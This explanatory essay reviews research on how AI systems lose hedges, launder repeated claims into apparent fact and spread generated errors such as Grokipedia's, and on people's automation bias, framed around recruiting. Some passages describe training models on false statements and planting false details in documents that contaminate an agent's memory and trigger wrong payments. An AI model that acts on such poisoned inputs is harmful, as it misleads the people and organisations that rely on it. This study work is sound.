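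The word "reportedly" barely helped, so a recruiter's note that kept it from the chatbot's answer about Helen Marsh might still have led a program to treat the inquiry as established. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama granted access on "reportedly", none of their explanations, 19 from each model, mentioned the doubt. Claude Sonnet's explanations mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases, but the model still granted access. More capable models may do better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings.

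Kwon also tested the opposite error, which is closer to an adverse action. In this test, Alice had admin access, but the record falsely listed her as only a viewer. When the record listed this as a fact, all three models refused every legitimate request. When it included the word "probably", Claude Sonnet and Llama referred the requests to a person, while GPT-4o-mini still refused them.

A hedge is useful only if it reflects how confident the writer was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the hedges that 13 models used with how consistently the models gave the same answer when asked again. The same word went with different levels of consistency on different tasks. A chatbot's "probably" therefore deserves less weight than one from a referee who chose words carefully, but someone reading a file that doesn't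 record who wrote the word can't tell which it is.

### Labels, instructions and a second source

Marking doubtful entries reduced errors with some models but not others. Kwon tested this with a record that gave Alice too high an access level. Without a tag, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests. An "unverified" tag cut this to 18% with Claude Sonnet and 33% with Haiku, but only to 71% with Llama, and it had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen. When the record was correct, the tag led Haiku to refer 74% of requests to a person, although Haiku had the right information to decide them.

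Kwon argues that a model can use the sentence and ignore the tag because the tag leaves the sentence as confident as before. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of Kwon's results. "Recorded but never verified" is also a label attached to a flat claim, yet it stopped nearly every wrong grant in the wording test. The exact phrasing may matter more than whether the doubt is in a label. Anyone who adds a status field to a file would need to test it on the program that will read it.

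A stronger instruction told the agent that the record was unreliable and that it should refer any decision that depended on it. The agent stopped granting access wrongly, but it also referred every request when the record was right. The record was its only information about Alice's access, so the instruction effectively told it never to decide. In a hiring office, referring decisions this way would protect an applicant if the person who received the referral looked into the claim, but would achieve little if that person could see only the same flag.

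Adding a second source worked. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory as well as the memory. The models followed the directory when the two disagreed and granted access when they agreed. Every decision was correct and none needed a person, even without a warning about the memory.

However, the directory was always right, and the agent's instructions described it as authoritative. An employer can check a nurse's registration in a similar way, but no directory could show whether an applicant was "linked to" an expenses inquiry. The second source also has to be independent, unlike the web pages in the test by Jiao and colleagues, which all repeated one guess.

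Another approach is to preserve the doubt when the claim enters the store. When Kwon told the extracting model to keep hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and confident statements remained usable. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) then compared writing the doubt in brackets after the claim with writing it in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model had to condense several notes into a very short summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt 30% of the time when it was in a labelled field and 14% when it was in brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time, respectively. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help.

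With Haiku, the summary usually lost even the labelled doubt, sometimes because it left out the whole claim. A label that survives may still not affect the decision, as happened with the "unverified" tag. Kwon had earlier run the comparison with only ten claims and found almost no difference between the formats, and the paper lists nine conclusions that Kwon has withdrawn. Kwon's openness is welcome, but this history is also a reason for caution about *Manufactured Confidence*, where some of the main results rest on four conversations or ten notes.

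### Evidence from less artificial text

One independent researcher designed all the tests about Alice and wrote most of the remarks in them. Other studies suggest the problem is real, though lost doubt may not be the main fault in ordinary office records.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 unedited stored memories. Between 17% and 21% had no support in the earlier conversation, even after a wider search. Some presented a plan as something that had happened, or claimed a causal link that nobody had mentioned between two true facts. Asking models to check memories before storing them was a poor safeguard, because they accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones. But a memory that seemed unsupported by its own citations was not necessarily wrong, since about 60% of such memories had support elsewhere in the conversation. Language models made most of the reference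 judgments in this study, so the rates may reflect their mistakes.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon extracted memories from real emails at Enron, a former energy company. Of the 29 that Kwon judged misleading, only two had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar limit. The other 27 were invented or wrongly inferred. One read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report. Among 20 misleading memories from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 had lost an expression of doubt or a similar limit.

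A personnel file probably falls between these, because leave requests and training records contain little hearsay but complaints and informal references contain a lot. The counts are rough because Kwon alone labelled the memories, and gave the same label 70% of the time on a second reading.

News and court documents are closer to what a recruiter or underwriter might search. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT and two Google tools about 300 documents, mostly of these kinds, on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often, they added their own interpretation or stated someone's opinion as fact, such as presenting a senator's view of TikTok as a plain statement of its dangers. The study covered one topic, one person judged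 the answers, and the tools date from mid-2025, but nobody wrote the documents to provoke these errors.

### One sentence on its way to a yes/no field

An invented example shows how the separate losses could combine. Daniel Price applies to manage a warehouse, and a recruiter writes down what a former colleague said on the phone. Each later version of the recruiter's note is based on the previous one.

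| Stage | Text | What it lost or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | A former colleague said in March that Price may have been asked to leave after a stock discrepancy, but the employer has not confirmed this. | Nothing yet |
| Paraphrase | Price was reportedly asked to leave in March after a stock discrepancy. | The colleague; "may have"; the lack of confirmation. March is now when he left, not when the colleague spoke. |
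| Fact extraction | Daniel Price was dismissed in March 2026 over missing stock. | "Reportedly". "Asked to leave" became "dismissed", "after" became "over", and a discrepancy became missing stock. A year appeared. |
| Yes/no field | Dismissed for misconduct: yes | The date, the stock and every detail that someone could check. "Misconduct" is new. |

The experiments give examples of most of these changes, including the added date and the added cause, but none tested the yes/no field or followed a claim about a job applicant through all the stages. A better model would help with the paraphrase and the extraction, but it could not put "may have" into a field that accepts only "yes" or "no".

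## Experiments on repeated claims mistaken for independent confirmation

Once Daniel Price's file says "Dismissed for misconduct: yes", the same entry can appear in an interview summary, an email and a recruitment agency's database. Someone who sees it four times may feel surer of it than someone who sees it once, but that is reasonable only if the other three entries came from other sources.

### How much a second report should count

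Suppose 1 in 100 applicants has a fraud conviction, and a source is 20 times as likely to report a conviction when it is real as when it is not. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reported conviction is real, and is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ …

Each L is a likelihood ratio, the chance of that report if the conviction is real divided by the chance of the same report if it is not. Here L is 20, and the odds that the conviction is real start at 1 to 99. One report makes them 20 to 99, a chance of about 17%. A second independent report makes them 400 to 99, or about 80%, and a third makes them 8,000 to 99, or about 99%.

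Three copies of one report still give about a 17% chance that the conviction is real. Someone copying the report would copy it either way, so each copy has an L of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

The formula holds only if 1 in 100 is the right starting figure for this applicant, 20 is the right ratio for each source, and the sources' errors are unrelated. The last condition can fail even if no source copies another. Two screening companies that search the same court database by name can both pick up the same stranger's conviction, and so can two chatbots that read the same article about a different Helen Marsh.

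Readers often can't tell whether the second source copied the first. Suppose each source reports 80% of real convictions and also reports one for 4% of people who have none, so L is still 20. If there is a 50% chance that the second source copied the first, its L falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04), or about 1.7. The two reports together give only about a 26% probability that the conviction is real, compared with 80% if they were independent. Even a 10% chance of copying lowers the probability to about 55%.

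### Twelve models and 100 weak claims

LaunderBench, the test that included the invented town of Veramoor, measures whether language models mistake repeated claims for independent confirmation. Jiao and colleagues had Claude Opus write 100 sets of five web pages, each set about an invented subject. In one set, four trade pages give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C. All four cite a hobbyist's blog, whose author has no data and calls the figure a hunch. Other claims started with an anonymous forum post, an unsourced wiki edit, a content-farm article, or fiction that later writers took as fact.

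Some sets were a simple chain of citations. In others, every page cited the origin directly, or two seemingly separate chains led back to it. Each model received the five pages in shuffled order, with the citations between them visible. It had to answer a question and state how well established the answer was. The subjects were invented so that models could not answer from memory.

Ninety-six of the claims also had a control, in which at least two independent primary records supported the same claim. For Karneth bronze, the records included a laboratory report and a registry entry. Without controls, a model that doubted everything would have got a perfect score.

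Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled whether each answer presented the claim as established. Five volunteers also labelled a sample of the answers, and their majority label on this point always matched the model's.

Seven of the twelve models presented 29% to 96% of the weak claims as established. The other five did so for 0% to 5%, and still accepted 79% to 100% of the controls. Claude Sonnet accepted the fewest controls, but 13 of its 20 rejections mentioned that the pages had placeholder web addresses, which is a fault of the test more than of the model.

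The six models that most often presented weak claims as established appealed to agreement between several sources in 79% of those answers. But when one page carried an editor's note that the figure was unverified and came from a single unsupported source, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established.

The percentages depend heavily on who wrote the pages. When o3 and a Gemini model each wrote 30 new sets, the average for the five commercial models in the worse group fell from 67% to 31% on o3's sets and 39% on the Gemini model's. Every commercial model stayed in the same group, better or worse, so the division between the groups is firmer evidence than any single rate.

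### Changing only the citation links

A model could do well on the main test without following any citations, because the text of many weak origins showed that they were weak. The hobbyist, for example, mentioned having no data. Jiao and colleagues therefore built 100 further pairs in which every page had the same neutral style, like an entry in a register. The two versions of a pair differed only in two citation links, which determined whether the pages all led back to a single origin or to two independent ones. A model that ignored the links would have no basis for treating the two versions differently.

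The table shows how often each model presented the claim as established.

| Model | Main test: weak claims, of 100 | Main test: controls accepted | Neutral pages, one origin, of 100 | Neutral pages, two origins, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100% | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100% | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100% | 89 | 100 |
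| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97% | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100% | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100% | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100% | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96% | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79% | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92% | 0 | 50 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus shifted decisively when the links changed. Haiku and Sonnet had rejected nearly every weak claim in the main test, but they accepted more than half of the one-origin claims once no page contained an admission of guesswork, so their earlier caution must have come mainly from the origin's wording. A further version of the test supports this. When the researchers rewrote the origins as personal guesses, no model accepted more than 4 of 100 claims, whether there was one origin or two.

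Some of the other models could not trace the links. When asked to name and count the origins, GPT-4o-mini never got both right. GPT-4.1 got both right for 91 of the one-origin sets but still presented 89 of those claims as established. Being able to trace a claim to its origin did not make the model take the origin into account in an ordinary answer.

The test used a single template, and a model that accepts nearly everything may detect the links but still give the same answer. Opus's score of 50 isn't clearly a fault, since two independent entries in an unknown register may not be enough to establish a claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer Google model outside the main group, accepted 18 one-origin claims and 99 two-origin claims, which suggests that stronger models tend to have this skill and that it is not confined to two companies.

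The neutral pages resemble a personnel file more than the hobbyist's blog does, because an "integrity flag" doesn't show that anyone guessed. But every LaunderBench page listed its citations, and office records seldom do, so even a model that follows links well would have none to follow. In a small pilot, the researchers removed the origin and left only the confident repetitions. GPT-4o-mini presented 23 of 30 claims as established, and Haiku, which had been very cautious in the main test, presented 5 of 30.

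### Passing on a judgement with the summary

Companies often split research between programs, with one reading the sources and another writing the answer. Jiao and colleagues ran a test with GPT-4o to see what happens to a doubtful claim when it passes from the first program to the second.

1. GPT-4o read the five pages and wrote a short briefing for a colleague.
2. In a second version, it also had to fill in a label for the claim, choosing between "independent primary sources", "single unverified origin", "circular reporting" and "unknown". It recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak or circular.
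3. GPT-4o then wrote the final answer without seeing the pages. With only its own briefing, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established.
4. With its own label attached to the briefing, it presented 3 as established. These were the three it had labelled wrongly.

Three other models went through the same steps. In the last column, each received a briefing and label from Claude Opus, which had labelled all 100 weak claims correctly.

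| Model | Weak claims it labelled correctly | Established, from its briefing alone | Established, with its own label | Established, with Opus's briefing and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

With Opus's labels, all four models also accepted all 96 controls, so the labels did not simply make them more timid.

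GPT-4o presented 72 of the claims as established when it had all the pages in front of it. Writing a briefing and working from that made the result only slightly worse, so Jiao and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that GPT-4o's good judgement is lost in this handoff. Asking it to judge the sources, and then keeping its verdict, made a larger difference. A recruiter who asks a chatbot to summarise what it found may likewise not be told about a weakness that the chatbot would have identified if asked how many sources there were.

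Wrong labels affect the answers just as strongly. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini label the claims, and it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak ones as resting on independent sources. The four models then wrote answers from those labels without seeing the pages, so they could not catch the mistakes. They presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 answers with a wrong label, and in none of the 236 with a correct one.

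A model that labels every claim as doubtful will catch the weak ones but also reject the well-supported ones. Mistral-7B, a small model, correctly marked all 100 weak claims as weak but recognised only one of the 96 controls as well supported. The labels also had no option for a common situation, in which several pages repeat a single genuine source, such as a newspaper report of a real court case.

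### Why this label worked when another leaked

These results seem to conflict with the finding in *Manufactured Confidence* that an "unverified" tag often failed to stop a program from acting on a false claim. The tag's effect also varied within that paper. In the test described earlier, it worked best with Claude Sonnet. But when Kwon attached the same kind of tag to false claims stored by the memory product mem0, Sonnet had the highest rate of wrong grants, 52%, and Llama the lowest, 28%. Without the tag, the rate was 72% for all five models.

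Kwon's explanation, that the sentence beside the tag still sounds confident, doesn't seem to hold in general. In one version of the LaunderBench test, the four models received their own briefings, which usually sounded confident, with a label from Opus that contradicted them. The models followed the label every time.

A better explanation is that LaunderBench explicitly instructed the models to answer "taking the provenance record into account" and to state how well established the claim was. Kwon's passive tag came with no such instruction. Kwon's results support this explanation, because Qwen ignored the tag but always followed an explicit instruction not to trust the record.

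The labels also contained different information. "Unverified" means only that nobody has checked a claim, which is true of most entries in an office file, including most of the accurate ones. "Single unverified origin" is based on a look at the sources, and LaunderBench's label came with a sentence explaining why it applied.

The tasks differed too. A model writing an answer can express doubt briefly, but Kwon's agent had to grant a request, refuse it or refer it to a person. This can't be the whole explanation, since labels have also worked where a program had to act. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six newer models as back-office assistants that paid invoices and sent reports. Some of the documents they read contained false details, such as a wrong bank account, which could stay in memory and cause a wrong action weeks later. In one version, the assistant could see labels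 marking memories from outside documents as untrusted, but it could still use those memories.

With those labels, false details led to a wrong action in 0% to 1% of cases for four models, 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. Without labels, the rates ranged from 2% to 93%. When a model had only an untrusted memory to rely on, Llama acted on it in 347 of 349 cases, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. When a trusted entry was also available, every model that used one of the two chose the trusted one.

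The model therefore matters a good deal, but it can't explain the whole conflict either. GPT-4o-mini was tested in both earlier studies, and it ignored Kwon's tag in one test but followed LaunderBench's label every time. None of the three studies varied the instruction, the wording of the label and the task one at a time.

### Generated biographies that other chatbots read

Claims also circulate among websites that repeat one another, and did so before chatbots existed. Jiao and colleagues collected 20 documented cases, including a claim that Mike Pompeo, a former US secretary of state, had served in the Gulf War. In ten cases, they could trace the claim to an unsourced Wikipedia edit older than every page repeating it. In six of those, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated its claim.

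When shown only the pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established, and Claude Opus presented one. When a page that exposed the error was added, GPT-4o-mini presented only one as established. In the ten cases with a known Wikipedia edit, adding the original unsourced edit instead of that page made no difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini treated the edit as another source that agreed. Opus recognised some of the stories from its training, so its result partly reflects memory.

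A language model can now also write the page where a claim first appears. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has articles written by the company's model, Grok. The historian Sir Richard Evans looked up his own entry soon after the launch. The Guardian reported that the entry named the wrong doctoral supervisor and the wrong predecessor in his Cambridge professorship, among other false statements.

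In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, a model from a different company, more than a dozen questions. Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal* reports that the model cited Grokipedia nine times and that one of the subjects was Evans's biography. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* adds that ChatGPT repeated claims about him that had already been discredited. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content has also appeared in Claude's answers.

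This is the clearest documented case of the loop for a named person. Someone who checked Grokipedia against ChatGPT would have found that they agreed, but the second answer would have had an L close to 1 in the calculation above. ChatGPT did cite its source, so a careful reader could have spotted the connection.

The Guardian's test was small and the newspaper chose the questions. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, report a broader count by the search analytics firm Ahrefs, which found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems by March. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, about 70 times as many. But most job applicants are obscure, and in the Guardian's test Grokipedia appeared in answers on obscure subjects rather than heavily scrutinised ones.

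*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) describes two Grokipedia articles about Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact. One article combined him with another Bill Adair, who died in 2002. It listed that man's 19 years in minor league baseball, then the journalist's Pulitzer Prize. The other article was about the right man, but he counted 32 errors in it, only seven of which were details that Grok seemed to have made up.

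Both articles were labelled "fact-checked by Grok", but Grok had also written them. A reader, or a model that had learned to rely on such labels, could mistake the label for independent confirmation. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found Grok was also submitting more than three-quarters of the suggested edits and approving them itself.

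Grokipedia's size did not guarantee a wide range of evidence. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recounts that its original entry on her contained a false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets, which she traced to a single commentator. According to EDMO, a European organisation that monitors disinformation, Evans found that the entry on Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, repeated falsehoods that Speer had spread about himself. A biography published in 2017 had already corrected them.

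### When corrections don't reach the copies

For part of 2026, people with errors in their Grokipedia entries had no working way to get them fixed. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion after late April. Before that, a typical suggestion received an answer within minutes. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and the site had not announced that reviews had stopped. Adair writes that updates resumed in late September. In the meantime, other chatbots could keep retrieving the uncorrected articles.

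Grokipedia's log of past corrections was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the log listed many accepted edits as rejected, although in several cases the article still contained the change. Someone trying to prove that Grokipedia had accepted a correction could have found it listed as rejected.

Publishing a correction elsewhere may not help much. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots repeated the claims both before and after the charity published its fact checks.

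Generated text can also reach other models through training, which is harder to trace than retrieval because a model has no page to cite for a claim it learned that way. Experiments can at least show what happens when researchers know the false text. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then tried to correct the models with further training on the true statements.

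They checked the correction in two ways. First, they tested whether a model preferred the true capital to the false one when completing a sentence. Second, they used a game with eight city cards. A fixed program asked the model seven questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers.

After the correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in the game, the program picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same corrective training but had never seen the false statements reached 88.4%.

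Only 25 of the 825 games ended with the false capital, so this result does not show that the corrected models still held the false belief. They seem to have lost the ability to answer the game's questions about those countries, because they answered "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was. The result is a good reason to test a correction with more than one direct question, but it comes from three runs of one model.

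It also comes from an extreme case, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. The researchers also tested a case closer to the web, where a bad biography appears alongside good ones. They added false statements without removing the true ones, and the corrected models still got 82.7% of the games right.

A second experiment used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales reported legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on those posts and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model stated that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure of 183, while others gave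 13, 18 or 133.

The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Posts that said "arrests for arson" led to false statements about arrests in 58.3% of answers even when the posts gave the correct number, 24, while posts with the wrong number but the correct wording led to none. If a false biography said that someone had served 21 years for fraud, a search for only "21 years" could therefore find nothing even though the model still described that person as a fraudster.

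## Experiments on people who check generated statements

Many of the false statements described so far would have done little harm if someone had compared them with a source. Researchers can test how well people do this by giving them wrong output from a program and counting how often they accept it. The strictest count includes only cases where someone had the right answer but dropped it after seeing the program's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, calls these cases negative consultations.

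### Biased recommendations in a hiring task

The University of Washington experiment mentioned earlier comes closest to a recruiter's work. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the choices of 528 of them. The task covered eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight low-paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher.

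In each of four rounds, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose that person. In every remaining round, the participant had picked two candidates from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often White candidates were the majority.

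The first round had no AI recommendations and served as the baseline. In the other rounds, participants saw simulated AI recommendations. Neutral recommendations favoured one candidate from each group. Moderately biased ones copied or reversed the racial preferences that three real language models had shown when ranking résumés. Severely biased ones favoured both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

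The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates, and how often participants chose a White majority.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: recommended | Well-paid jobs: chosen | Low-paid jobs: recommended | Low-paid jobs: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
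| Moderate bias against them | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the hiring recommendations were moderately biased, participants followed them almost exactly. When the bias was severe, participants resisted a little, but still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs. Having a low opinion of the recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. Those who called them poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for well-paid jobs when the recommendations severely favoured non-White candidates.

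The experiment tested recommendations, not false factual statements. The researchers deliberately made the four qualified candidates about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the AI and may have used it to break a tie. They might have resisted more if the AI had recommended someone worse, or had stated that a candidate had a conviction. The participants were not necessarily recruiters. The most common answer about their experience of hiring or managing staff was "a small amount" (39.2%), although experience made no clear difference to the results.

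To test a possible remedy, the experiment had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking it first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs by about 13%, and lowered the preference for Asian candidates for low-paid jobs by a similar amount. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Even if taking the test first did change whom participants preferred, nothing suggests that it made them examine the recommendations more closely.

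### Wrong advice in other work

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even when they could work out the answer themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

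Later studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals did much better with correct AI advice than with none, but significantly worse with wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using a language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong. Training may help. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, more senior trainees were much less susceptible, but the study included only 20 residents.

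Expertise does not guarantee that journalists will check generated text either. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) describes a newsroom project in which a model turned articles into video scripts. Some of the scripts contained made-up phrases, and professional journalists filmed them without correcting the phrases.

Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to judge whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. Participants first gave their own answer under a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that the researchers attributed to an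 AI system or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Rejecting correct advice was a more common mistake. But these percentages seem to include the half of trials in which the advice was right, because the 1,592 trials counted for the public are about as many as 702 people would produce in all their easier rounds with AI advice. If so, the public switched in about 18% of trials with wrong advice and the cadets in about 8%, which is still far less often than the radiologists did.

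In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The public therefore had a good reason to take advice, so the comparison doesn't prove that military training made the difference.

Evidence from real consultations is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help with their patients. A classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors without it, which is good evidence that they did not just paste in the chatbot's text. However, the comparison doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong. Doctors may also ignore a model that is right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier experiment in which access to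 GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

A recruiter is more like the radiologists in one respect, because most of what a chatbot produces will be correct and the recruiter will come to expect that. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore catch a smaller share of a chatbot's errors as it improves, even though it makes fewer of them.

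### What makes people more likely to check

Having people decide before they see the output is the remedy with the clearest support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews research on people before testing similar remedies on a model, concludes that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Everyone in the aircraft experiment decided first, which may partly explain the low rates, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

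A recruiter could apply this method to a match score by rating the application before looking at the score. The method is less useful for a factual claim, such as a statement that Helen Marsh was linked to an expenses inquiry, because nobody can decide in advance whether it is true. The recruiter can at most write down what the application establishes before reading the chatbot's statement, so that anything the chatbot adds is easy to spot.

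Findings on time pressure conflict, and *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes from them that its effect may depend on the task. The hiring and aircraft experiments both imposed time limits on everyone, so neither can show what difference more time would have made. People in the hiring task had about a minute for each qualified résumé and followed the AI closely, while the cadets in the aircraft task had seconds and mostly kept their own answers. Lack of time therefore can't fully explain why people follow AI, though it may still matter for checks like the two-minute ones in social work.

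Accountability is also a plausible remedy, but the evidence for it is thinner. Bengio and colleagues list it among the measures researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation, and they report that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with it. Its effect may depend on what the person has to answer for. If a recruiter only has to sign a statement that she has checked a file, she can sign without checking. Requiring her to name the document she checked would make her find it first. Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", which test whether employees depend too much on AI. An employer could run one by adding known false statements to practice files and counting how many its staff catch.

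Checking a statement takes less effort when the source is easy to access, and the labelling experiment described earlier suggests that this matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify.

A model's explanation is a poor substitute for the source. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the relevant paragraph of a court judgment makes a claim about an applicant easy to check in this way. A fluent account of why the model rated the applicant as risky does not, and may give the recruiter more reasons to believe a false claim.

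### Remembering where a claim came from

A person who has forgotten that a claim came from a chatbot has no reason to check it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly people forget this. Their participants were 184 adults in the US and UK, most of whom used AI at least several times a week.

Participants wrote five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. They wrote each idea in a few keywords, using a chatbot for half of the problems. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, again using the chatbot half of the time. There were four combinations, since the idea and the sentence could each come from the participant or the chatbot. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they had to recall whether they had used the chatbot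 for the idea and for the sentence. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Remembered the idea's source | Remembered the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

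When participants had written a sentence themselves using the chatbot's idea, they usually believed the idea was their own. They identified its source correctly 37.7% of the time, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. Their confidence in those answers averaged 80 out of 100 and did not predict whether they were right. Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

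The recruiter in the invented example did much the same thing when she reworded a chatbot's claim in a note. If she reads "expenses inquiry" a week later, the wording will be familiar because it is hers. If she had pasted the chatbot's sentence unchanged, she might recognise it as someone else's, though the note would preserve the false claim more completely.

Participants had to recall who thought of an idea. A recruiter would know that she didn't invent an applicant's history, but she would have to remember whether she read it in a reference, heard it on the phone or saw it in a chatbot's answer. The experiment didn't test this, and an alarming claim about a real person may be more memorable than an idea about plastic. Even so, after a week, memory was an unreliable way to fill in a missing source.

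### Whether readers can tell, and what labels change

A colleague who never saw the chatbot can't rely on a text's style to tell whether a chatbot wrote it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research summaries to people with training or experience in machine learning. The summaries were written by a human, written by a model, or written by a human and then edited by a model. In the group that had to guess the source, 33 people judged 98 summaries and got 35 right, or 36%, when chance would give 33%. They identified three of the 33 fully generated summaries and took 20 of them for entirely human-written. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small system that was already old by 2026.

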